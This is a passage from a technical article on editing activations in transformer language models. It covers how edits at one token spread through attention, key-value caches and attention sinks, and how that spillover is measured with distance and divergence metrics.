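# Locality and side effects of editing activations in transformer language models

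## What does it mean to edit the activation of one token?

To edit a language model's activations, a researcher runs the model on a text, overwrites some of the numbers it computes on the way to its prediction, lets the run finish, and compares the outcome with an unedited run. The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, don't change. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's output by the computation inside it. Some researchers edit activations to find out where a model holds a fact or a grammatical feature, and others to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. Both groups speak of editing "one token", and understanding that phrase requires knowing the basic parts of the model.

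### Tokens, positions, layers and states

Most of today's language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its place in the sequence. If each word in "The author that the teachers admire is happy" is one token, "author" has position 2, "admire" position 6 and "is" position 7. Rarer words are split into several tokens. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026), so anyone editing the activations for that word has to choose among four positions or edit all four.

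The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector for each position, called the state at that position and layer, or the residual-stream activation. The smaller version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers and states of 768 numbers. Eight positions therefore have 96 states, not counting those of the marker tokens BERT adds to its input. The word *author* has twelve of these states, one per layer, so an experimenter has to name a layer as well as a position.

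Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its output to the state. Leaving out a rescaling step, the state $h$ at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $f$ from the feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over the positions it may draw on, and adds up vectors derived from the states there, in proportion to those weights. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with weights of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this movement of information the fundamental action of a head. The feed-forward layer moves nothing. It takes the state at one position, transforms it and adds the result back at the same position, using the same weights everywhere.

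*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which writes new content directly into a transformer's components, finds that a change to the content an attention head carries is diluted, because the head's output is a mixture over other positions. A feed-forward unit's output depends only on its own position, so a change there can be strong and local within that layer. The next layer's attention can then carry part of the change to other positions.

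A token's state therefore soon holds information about other words too. By the middle layers, the state at "admire" may contain information about the author, the teachers and the clause they appear in, and overwriting that state overwrites this information as well. Elhage and colleagues avoid the older term "embedding" for these vectors partly because they believe the residual stream often reserves some of its directions for tokens other than the current one.

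### Decoders and encoders

Attention can draw on different positions in different types of model. In a decoder, the type behind GPT and most current chatbots, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The state at "author" therefore doesn't depend on the words after it, and an edit at "admire" can't change it. A decoder predicts the next token at every position, so its choice between "is" and "are" comes from the last state at "admire". That position directly follows a plural noun, "teachers", and the information that the subject is singular has to reach it from "author", four positions back.

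In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced an encoder in which every position draws on both sides of the sentence in all layers. They trained it to recover hidden tokens, which made up 15 percent of each sequence. To test such a model on the example sentence, one hides the verb and reads the prediction at its position, where both "author" and "happy" are available. An edit at "admire" can change the state at earlier tokens, including "author" and the opening "The". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) consider most of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* relevant to encoders, although it covers decoders. But an edit in a decoder can affect only its own and later positions, so an experiment on BERT cannot simply stand in for one on a decoder when the question is how an edit spreads.

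### Kinds of edit

Researchers change a state in several ways, and the results do not answer the same question.

| Edit | What the state *h* becomes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | zeros, or in a milder form the average state over many texts | whether the prediction depends on anything in the state |
| Noise | *h* plus random numbers, or a random vector of equal length | whether disruption at this point matters |
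| Patching | the state from a run on another text | whether the state carries what distinguishes the two texts |
| Steering | *h* plus a multiple of a fixed vector | whether a push in that direction changes behaviour |
| Subspace edit | *h* with only its component along a few directions changed | whether those directions carry the property |

Zeroing the activation is the crudest edit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation and regard using the average as slightly more principled. They also stress how much information one state contains. A model completing "The Colosseum is in", for example, has to represent that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and which landmark it concerns. Removing the state damages whatever information it held. Ferrando and colleagues warn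 that zeroing and noise can both take the model away from the activations it normally produces, so a failure under those conditions may reveal little about how it normally works.

Patching avoids part of this problem by taking the replacement state from a real run. The experimenter mainly has to choose the other text. For "The author that the teachers admire", a run on "The authors that the teachers admire" gives a state at position 2 that differs in number, while a run on "The pilot that the teachers admire" gives one that differs in identity but not in number. If patching in the state from "authors" changes a decoder's prediction from "is" to "are", then the state at that position and layer carried the subject's number in a form that later layers could use.

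Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of copying also matters. Suppose a model behaves correctly on a clean text and fails on a corrupted one. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the correct behaviour, while copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state it replaces is necessary to maintain that behaviour. A state can be sufficient but not necessary, or the reverse.

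A patch can change a model's output as expected even when its content hardly matters. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied small Pythia models on unfinished sentences with two names. In a typical one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The researchers measured the logit difference, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, it averaged +3.790 over their prompts. When they replaced the state at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with the state from a text that had another name in that place, the average fell to −0.333. Replacing it with a random vector of matching length gave almost the same result, −0.336. Only the random control showed that the model needed an intact state at that position and that the content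 of the patch made almost no difference.

Steering adds the same vector regardless of the current activation. A common way to compute the vector, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to average the activations from each of two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference. A scaling factor then sets the strength. Papers differ widely in where they add the vector. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) adds emotion directions at every token of the text, in amounts equal to 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of the length of the original activation. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a study of models that give way to a user's stated beliefs, edits only the position where it reads off the answer and leaves the whole prompt unedited. Papers describe both procedures as interventions on activations, although only the second is an edit to a single position.

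Steering results are harder to interpret when the steering vector is large, because it may push the model's state further than any ordinary change of input would. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore includes a test in which the vector is the same size as the difference between the model's own activations on two matched prompts. A direction that still works at that size is better evidence about what the model normally does than one that must be scaled up much further, though the latter may still be useful for control.

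The narrowest of these edits changes a state along a few directions and leaves the rest. The example sentence comes from such an experiment, by Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. They trained a linear classifier to tell BERT's states for singular subjects from those for plural ones, and took the classifier's weight vector as a direction. Then they removed that direction from the states, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until they had up to eight perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ out of 768. Writing $\lambda_j$ for the state's coordinate along $b_j$, the edited state is

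$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the coordinates become zero, which should erase the subject's number. With $\alpha = 2$ each coordinate changes sign, which should turn singular into plural. Hao and Linzen also tried $\alpha = 3$ and $\alpha = 5$. One can also patch a subspace by replacing its coordinates with those from another run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes patching a single neuron as the special case where the subspace lies along that neuron's axis.

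Such edits can be intricate. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by reassigning "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaves as if the sentence were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", which contains the same words.

### Changing the word, the state or the weights

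A simpler intervention is to replace "author" with "authors" in the text and run the model again. Dahiya and Blondin list this separately, as an edit of the input token. It shows that the model is sensitive to the difference, but not where or how the model uses it. An edit to a state takes effect later in the computation. If the experimenter patches position 2 after layer 5, attention in layers 1 to 5 may already have copied "singular" to "that" and "admire", and any such copies remain. The model then has a plural at one position and perhaps traces of a singular at others, a combination that no sentence would produce. The two procedures are equivalent only before the first layer, where replacing the starting vector of the one word that differs is the same as replacing the word.

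An edit to an activation ends with the run, or as soon as the researcher stops applying it, whereas an edit to the weights affects every later input. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the example of making a model answer that Watts Humphrey works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The usual method is to pick one weight matrix $W$ and look for a change $\Delta$ such that $W + \Delta$ turns the vector for the chosen subject into one that yields the new answer, while keeping the effect of $\Delta$ on a sample of vectors from other texts close to zero. The second condition is necessary because the same matrix is applied at every position of every text.

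Dahiya and Blondin distinguish two interventions. One grafts an activation from a later stage of training into an earlier one, which tests whether that activation is enough to change the behaviour. The other transplants the weights of an attention head into the earlier model, which then computes its own activations. In their three main models, the transplant recovered between 35 and 68 percent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

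### Two senses of "local"

Researchers use the word "local" in two senses. Hao and Linzen call an intervention local when they apply it only at the subject's position, and global when they apply it at every position. Liu and colleagues use "edit locality", or "specificity", to mean that an edit leaves the model's other knowledge intact.

An edit at one position can change several properties. Replacing the whole state at "author" with one from a sentence about pilots changes number, profession and whatever else the state contained. An edit can also cover the whole sentence and affect a single property. Hao and Linzen tested for this by applying their number edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and it did not worsen BERT's predictions of those words. The same edit along eight random directions multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 52.8 on average. This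 is good evidence that the edit was selective, but it comes from one 2023 experiment on BERT, with sentences built to a uniform template.

Spillover is any change in states or predictions at positions that the researcher did not edit. A side effect is any change that the edit was not meant to cause, at any position. Suppose that someone edits the state at "author" in a decoder to make the subject plural. The model predicts the verb at "admire", so the edit can change "is" to "are" only through spillover, which is intended here. If the prediction at "author" changes from "that" to "who", that change is a side effect but not spillover. If the model, given "is", no longer predicts "happy" next, that change is both spillover and a side effect.

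## How does an edit at one token reach other tokens?

Only attention moves information between positions, so an edit to one token's state can reach another token in just two ways. It can change how much weight an attention head gives the edited position, and it can change what that position contributes to the head's output.

### Keys and values

From the state at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For a position $i$ that is collecting information, the head then computes

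$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_w/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The score of position $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. It is large when the query and the key point the same way. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights $\alpha$ that add up to 1. The head's output $z_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $\alpha$. The sums run over positions up to $i$ in a decoder and over the whole text in an encoder.

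Editing the state at position $j$ changes its query, key and value vectors in the next layer. The new value changes what other positions receive from $j$. The new key changes their attention scores for $j$, which changes how much they receive from $j$ and, because the attention weights sum to 1, how much they receive from every other position. The new query affects only what $j$ itself receives.

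A head with three tokens can show both routes. Suppose the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the values are the single numbers 2, 1 and 0.

| Change at the first token | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 1.36 |
| value from 2 to −2 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | −0.94 |
| score from 1 to 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| both | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.33 |

The two effects don't simply add up. Lowering the score reduces the output when the value is 2 and raises it when the value is −2. For small changes to the first token's value $v_1$ and score $s_1$, calculus gives the reason:

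$$dz = \alpha_1 \, dv_1 + \alpha_1 (v_1 - z)\, ds_1$$

A change in the score affects the output in proportion to the gap between the token's value and the current output $z$. This gap is positive before the value changes (2 − 1.36) and negative afterwards (−2 + 0.94). Both terms also contain $\alpha_1$, so a small edit at a position that receives almost no attention has little effect on other positions. A large edit can still have a noticeable effect, because it may raise the score enough for the position to receive attention it didn't have before.

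Experimenters can remove the first token's contribution through either its value or its attention weight. Value Zeroing sets the value to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged, which gives an output of 0.21 in this example. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead removes the token's attention weight and scales up the other weights so that they again add up to 1. The two remaining tokens then have a weight of 0.5 each, and the output is 0.5.

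In most current models, attention doesn't work on the state directly. The model first rescales it to a standard length, a step that the formula above leaves out. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the version in the Llama models, apart from a learned scale, as

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $n$ is the number of entries in the state. Doubling a whole state therefore has no effect on the keys and values of the next layer. Adding a large vector in one direction, on the other hand, shrinks everything else. Take a state with the entries 3, 4 and 0, whose length is 5, and add 12 to the last entry. The length becomes 13, and after rescaling the first two entries are only 38 percent as large as before. A strong steering vector can thus weaken information that lies in quite different directions, before any other position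 has drawn on the state. An edit that only flips the sign of some coordinates keeps the length and avoids this.

### Which states can change

Suppose an experimenter edits the state at position $j$ after layer $l$ of a decoder. The edit cannot change the states at earlier positions. Later positions keep their old states at layer $l$ but can change from layer $l+1$ on. If $l$ is the last layer, no attention follows, so the edit can alter only the prediction at $j$.

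An edit at layer $l$ can first affect other tokens in the next layer, because the attention in layer $l$ has already run when the edit takes place. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) confirms this by editing states to shift attention towards or away from certain tokens. In all its reported runs, the attention statistic at the edited layer stays the same.

In a 12-layer decoder processing the seven tokens of "The author that the teachers admire is", an edit at "author" after layer 5 can change 43 of the 84 states. These are the edited state and the states at six positions in each of the seven remaining layers. In an encoder of the same size, the edit could change 50 states because it could also affect "The". Distance doesn't change these counts, since a single layer with ordinary attention can carry a change from the second token to the two-thousandth. Some models restrict certain layers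 to a window of recent tokens, so a change may need several layers to reach a distant position.

An edit cannot affect states outside its reach, and it may have little effect on those within it. Patching "author" after layer 12 cannot turn "is" into "are", because the model predicts the verb at "admire" and no attention layers remain to move the new grammatical number there. This failure would not be evidence about what the state at "author" contains. A patch after layer 11 can change the verb only if a head in layer 12 moves the subject's number to "admire".

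The edited position still receives information from earlier positions, so later layers may restore part of what the edit removed. Dahiya and Blondin replace the state at one position across a band of layers, which limits this restoration within the band. It also makes the result less precise, because an effect from a three-layer band shows that something in those layers matters, but not at which layer other positions picked it up.

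### Text generated after the edit

A decoder produces its answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, it stores the keys and values of every processed position, in every layer, in a key-value cache. It first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. At each later step, it computes only the newest position and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

An edit made once during prefill can affect the entire answer. If an experimenter edits the activation at the token "author" after layer 5 and then switches the edit off, the cache still holds altered keys and values for that position from layer 6 on. Later positions in the prompt attend to that position in layer 6, so their own cached keys and values may differ from layer 7 on. Every generated token can attend to all of these altered entries. To remove them, the experimenter would have to recompute the prompt without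 the edit.

Blocking attention to the edited position afterwards doesn't fully remove the edit's effects, because later positions have already taken in information from it. The same problem arises in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which blocks later text from attending to one step of a model's written reasoning. Removing that step should also change the keys and values of the steps in between, but the method treats those changes as second-order effects and omits them. This approximation is reasonable when the steps in between depend little on the removed step, but poor when they repeat its result.

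*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) makes practical use of the cache. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text. In a decoder, this token can attend only to itself, so its state holds no information about the prompt. The method lifts this restriction at one layer, only during prefill, so that the token can collect information from the whole prompt. The model then runs normally, and the token's new keys and values in the later layers remain available throughout the answer. On four models that take images and text, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, not much more than the variation between runs. Still, the method shows that changing one position at one layer can influence a long answer without further intervention. It also shows that the reach rules depend on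 the restriction on attention and no longer hold when that restriction is changed.

An edit can also reach later tokens through the words the model generates. If the edit changes the first word of an answer, the model receives that word as input and continues from it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches the final position of a prompt and examines the text that follows. The patches strongly shifted the model's answers, which the study attributes to the final position being the most sensitive place to patch. The model predicts the next word directly from that position, so the patch can affect that word without attention carrying it to another position.

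An edit after the last layer doesn't change the cache, so it can influence later text only through the token it changes. An edit at an earlier layer can also act through the cache. Feeding the edited run's text to an unedited model helps separate these two effects, because any difference from the original answer then comes from the text alone.

As an answer grows, an edited prompt position shares attention with more generated tokens. This alone may weaken the position's influence, even though its cached vectors stay the same.

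### Sensitivity between two positions

The reach rules determine which states can change. Theorists use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another, to measure the size of the change. Its norm, written with double bars below, measures how strongly the final state at position $i$ responds to a small change in the starting vector at position $j$. A norm near zero means that such a change has almost no effect on the final state at $i$.

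Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive a bound for decoders:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_i^{(L)}}{\partial h_j^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } j \to i} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{i,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,j}$$

A path lists the position of the change after each layer. At each layer, the change either stays in place or moves to a later position, and the path ends at $i$ after layer $L$. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads. When the change stays in place, $\bar{\alpha}$ includes an extra term for the residual connection, which passes a state on without attention. The constant $C$ reflects how much a layer can magnify a difference. The same reasoning applies to an edit after layer $l$ if the product starts at layer $l+1$. There are 210 such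 paths from "author" after layer 5 to "admire" after layer 12.

A smaller case, with three tokens and two layers of one head each, can be worked out by hand. Both layers use the same attention weights. Token 1 attends only to itself. Token 2 puts 0.4 of its attention on token 1 and 0.6 on itself, and token 3 puts 0.2 on token 1, 0.3 on token 2 and 0.5 on itself. Adding a token at the front that takes 80 percent of each original token's attention reduces each of these weights to a fifth of its value.

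| Path from token 1 to token 3 | Without the extra token | With it |
|---|---|---|
| stay, then move to 3 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 | 1.2 × 0.04 = 0.048 |
| move to 2, then to 3 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.005 |
| move to 3, then stay | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 | 0.04 × 1.1 = 0.044 |
| sum | 0.82 | 0.097 |

The extra token cuts the sum to about an eighth of its previous value. The path through token 2 shrinks the most, by a factor of 25, because it depends on attention twice.

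In many models the first token is an attention sink: it receives much of the attention but contributes little content. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence token on a typical prompt. They argue that sinks help by slowing the mixing of information between tokens, which would otherwise make the tokens' states too similar in a deep model.

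One experiment used Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024, and a paragraph about Shakespeare. It changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same, and compared the states across the model with those for the original text. The change affected the states much more without the beginning-of-sequence token than with it.

The experiment changes an input word before the first layer, so it doesn't show how far an edit to a middle-layer state would spread. It also uses only one paragraph and one pair of words. Removing the first token does more than remove a sink. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that all the Gemma models they tested predict text worse without that token. Part of the wider spread may therefore come from running the model in a condition it was not trained for.

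To keep the derivation manageable, Barbero and colleagues treat queries and keys as independent of the values, which holds the attention weights fixed. Their bound therefore covers the value route but omits the key route. In this section's first example, it would allow for the fall from 1.36 to −0.94 but not for the further move to −0.33. In a real model, keys and values come from the same state, so the true sensitivity can exceed the bound. The factor $C^L$ can also become enormous in a model with dozens of layers. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) reports that researchers on graph neural networks, where similar bounds originated, almost never compute them directly because of the computation required at scale. The formula is better suited to comparing attention patterns than to predicting the effect of a particular edit.

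### Editing an attention sink

Sinks may dampen the spread of edits made at other tokens, but an edit to the sink itself can spread more widely. This is because attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the surplus often collects on tokens with little meaning. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. That token's value vector is very short, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there.

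Suppose an attention sink with value 0 receives 0.8 of a head's attention, and two other tokens with values 2 and 1 receive 0.1 each. The head's output is 0.3. Giving the sink an ordinary value of 2 raises the output to 1.9. Changing the sink's key so that it loses all its attention instead raises the output to 1.5, because the other two tokens then receive 0.5 each. Either change can affect every later position in every head that relies on the sink.

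Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, made both kinds of change in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. When a sink's value was close to zero, setting it to exactly zero or replacing it with another sink's value made little difference. Replacing it with an ordinary value, or removing the attention to the sink, disrupted the states of the image patches. Other sinks had values of normal size, which add a shared component to many positions, and these sinks were sensitive to zeroing. A high attention weight alone is therefore not enough to determine which edits are safe. Positions in vision transformers can attend to later positions, so these results only partly apply to language models.

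Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers inside a state can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, up to four such numbers appear after layer 2, always in the same two of the 4,096 entries. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In later layers, attention concentrates on those tokens.

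The researchers set only these four numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on one standard text collection went from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm, and neither did replacing the four large numbers with their averages over other texts, which left perplexity at 5.47. The model evidently needed these numbers to be present but hardly needed them to vary with the input. The tokens containing them added nearly the same values to every other position, so they worked like a constant term in the model's computation.

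Later work showed that this fragility isn't universal. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models, with the beginning-of-sequence token included. The table gives perplexity on the same text collection.

| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
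| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Even two sizes of Gemma 3 respond quite differently to edits at the first position. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign of which models would be fragile, so anyone making such an edit has to test it on the model they are using.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how massive activations help produce an attention sink. When the model rescales the state, a few huge entries push all the others close to zero. Different tokens with massive activations therefore end up as almost the same vector, and so have almost the same key, which many heads have learned to favour. Zeroing the huge entries affects both the key and the value, because it removes that shared key and lets the rest of the state feed into the value. A steering vector of ordinary length, by contrast, barely changes a state that contains an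 entry of 2,000.

Sinks can also form without such large numbers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with a different form of rescaling that kept the largest entries at 153 instead of 3,818. Those models predicted text equally well and had even more sinks. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the sink depends on the token's place in the sequence. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) zeroed the first token's word vector but kept its position information, and the token still received 99.7 percent of its normal attention. An edit that deletes everything specific to a word can therefore leave its token acting as a sink.

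Patching between two prompts, a common practice, avoids the problem at the first position if both prompts begin with the same token. A decoder then computes identical states for that token at every layer, so patching it changes nothing. Zeroing, adding noise and steering at all positions don't avoid the problem, because they can change the first token's state.

An edit that skips the first token can still hit an attention sink. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, identified secondary sinks, which are ordinary tokens that turn into sinks in the middle layers. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, this happened at layer 22, at positions as late as 9,530. Line breaks and single digits were typical cases. The researchers found secondary sinks in most of the larger Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, but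 none in Llama 3.1 8B or Code Llama.

They then replaced the states of tokens that were going to become sinks, at various earlier layers, with the average state of tokens that were not sinks. This often prevented the sink from forming, and did so more often when the swap took place at a later layer. One plausible reason is that after an early swap, the remaining layers can still rebuild what makes the token a sink. An edit meant only to change an unremarkable digit may thus also change how later positions distribute their attention many layers further on. Wong and colleagues measured whether the sink appeared and left its effect on generated text as an open question.

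## How is spillover measured?

The reach rules determine which states an edit can change. Researchers measure how much those states change by running the model with and without the edit and comparing the two runs.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose an experimenter edits the state at "author" after layer 5 of a 12-layer decoder. The measurement takes four steps.

1. Run the model on "The author that the teachers admire is" without the edit. Save the state at every position after every layer, and the next-token distribution at every position.
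2. Run the same text again, overwrite the state at "author" after layer 5, and save the same quantities.
3. For each position and layer, compute the distance between the two saved states. For each position, compute the distance between the two predictions.
4. Set aside the results for "author". Any difference that remains is spillover.

This gives 84 distances between states and seven between predictions. Only 43 of the 84 states can change, so the other 41 distances should be zero, and confirming this is a simple check of the code. In practice they may be slightly above zero, because computers round numbers and the rounding can depend on how the program groups texts for processing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured this noise in GPT-2 small by repeating their runs in reverse order and in batches of seven instead of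 16. The effects they were studying were more than ten times the noise in all 281 cases, but the effects in a comparison group exceeded that threshold in only 111 of 268, so they left the comparison between the two groups unresolved.

Patching needs one more run, on the text that supplies the new state, and the two texts must line up token by token. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from damaged input, excludes every pair whose texts differ in length.

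### Distances between states

Let $h$ be a state in the unedited run and $\tilde h$ the state at the same position and layer in the edited run. The two common distances are

$$d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{h \cdot \tilde h}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert \tilde h \rVert}, \qquad d_{E} = \lVert h - \tilde h \rVert$$

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the states and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths. If an edit turns (3, 4) into (6, 8), the cosine distance is 0 and the Euclidean distance is 5. For the next layer's attention, 0 is the right answer because the rescaling step cancels the doubling. But the state is still twice as long, so whatever the following layers add to it is half as large relative to the state. The Euclidean distance reflects the doubling, but a distance of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing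 that the original state also had length 5.

A single huge entry can make different states look alike under cosine distance. For example, the states (2000, 10, 0) and (2000, 0, 10) have a cosine distance of 0.000025 but a Euclidean distance of 14. Measurements of spillover at an attention sink should therefore include both distances.

Neither distance shows whether a difference affects the model's predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the states for one word, such as "bank", in two sentences that give it different meanings. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate layer, to get a prediction from every layer. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine distance for words with unrelated meanings rose from 0.069 in the early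 layers to 0.215 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.167 in the late ones. The KL divergence between the predictions kept growing, from 2.08 to 10.70 to 16.45 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the states also drew closer in late layers while the predictions moved apart. A small cosine distance in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that an edit had little effect.

In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, Scott and colleagues found a median distance of 0.546 between uses of an ambiguous word in its two meanings, and 0.223 for an ordinary word that only changed position, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". A distance of 0.2 can therefore arise without any change in a word's meaning.

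### Distances between predictions

KL divergence compares two whole next-token distributions. If $P$ is the unedited distribution and $Q$ the edited one,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that the unedited model gives "is" a probability of 0.7 and "are" 0.3, and that the edit makes them equally likely. Then

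$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.236 - 0.153 \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.09 here, but the order matters more for lopsided predictions. Between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.64 in one order and 1.61 in the other, so researchers have to state which order they used.

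The logit difference compares only two tokens. Because a softmax converts logits into probabilities, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. In the example, it falls from ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to 0. The two measures can disagree when the example includes a third outcome, "any other token".

| Prediction | "is" | "are" | other | KL divergence from the unedited run | Logit difference |
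|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| verb now uncertain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| number reversed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.85 |
| verb mostly lost | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.85 |

In the last row, the edit has nearly destroyed the model's ability to continue with a verb, yet the logit difference is the same as before. KL divergence reflects this damage, but it is also well above zero when the edit successfully reverses number, so it does not distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. It is therefore most useful at positions, or on test texts, where the edit should change nothing. REMEDI, a 2023 method for editing facts, uses a KL penalty in training to limit unwanted changes in predictions.

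Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also improve when a patch simply damages the model. After a corrupted prompt, a model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that pushes its prediction towards uniform lowers the wrong answer's score and raises the logit difference. They advise checking each answer's score separately. A single probability is even harder to interpret because, by their account, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

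KL divergence becomes infinite if the edited model gives zero probability to a token to which the unedited model gives a nonzero probability. Real models never give exactly zero, but a computer may round a tiny probability down to zero. Scott and colleagues added $10^{-10}$ to guard against this but still obtained infinite values in the last layers of the larger models, where some predictions were almost certain. They left those values out of their rankings, so the rankings, if anything, understate how far the late-layer predictions diverged.

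The same study swapped states between the two sentences and scored each swap with a ratio of KL divergences:

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{swapped} \,\|\, \text{receiving sentence})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{swapped} \,\|\, \text{source sentence})}$$

The ratio is near zero if the swap changes nothing, and large if the swap moves the prediction from the receiving sentence's to the source sentence's. If the prediction matches the source's exactly, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. For GPT-2 small, the median was about 0.1 in early layers, 22 to 25 in middle layers and 820 to 1,033 in late layers. A ratio of 25 already means that the prediction is far closer to the source's, so the rise to 820 is a smaller change than it appears. With numerator $a$ and denominator $b$, the bounded version $a/(a+b)$ would give roughly 0.1 for early layers, 0.96 for middle layers and 0.999 for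 late layers.

The reach rules also help interpret such results. One example pair from the swap experiment is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The sentences differ only after "bank", so a decoder's states at "bank" are identical in both, and swapping them can't change anything. The large effects must come from pairs that differ earlier or from swaps at a later position.

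### The restored share

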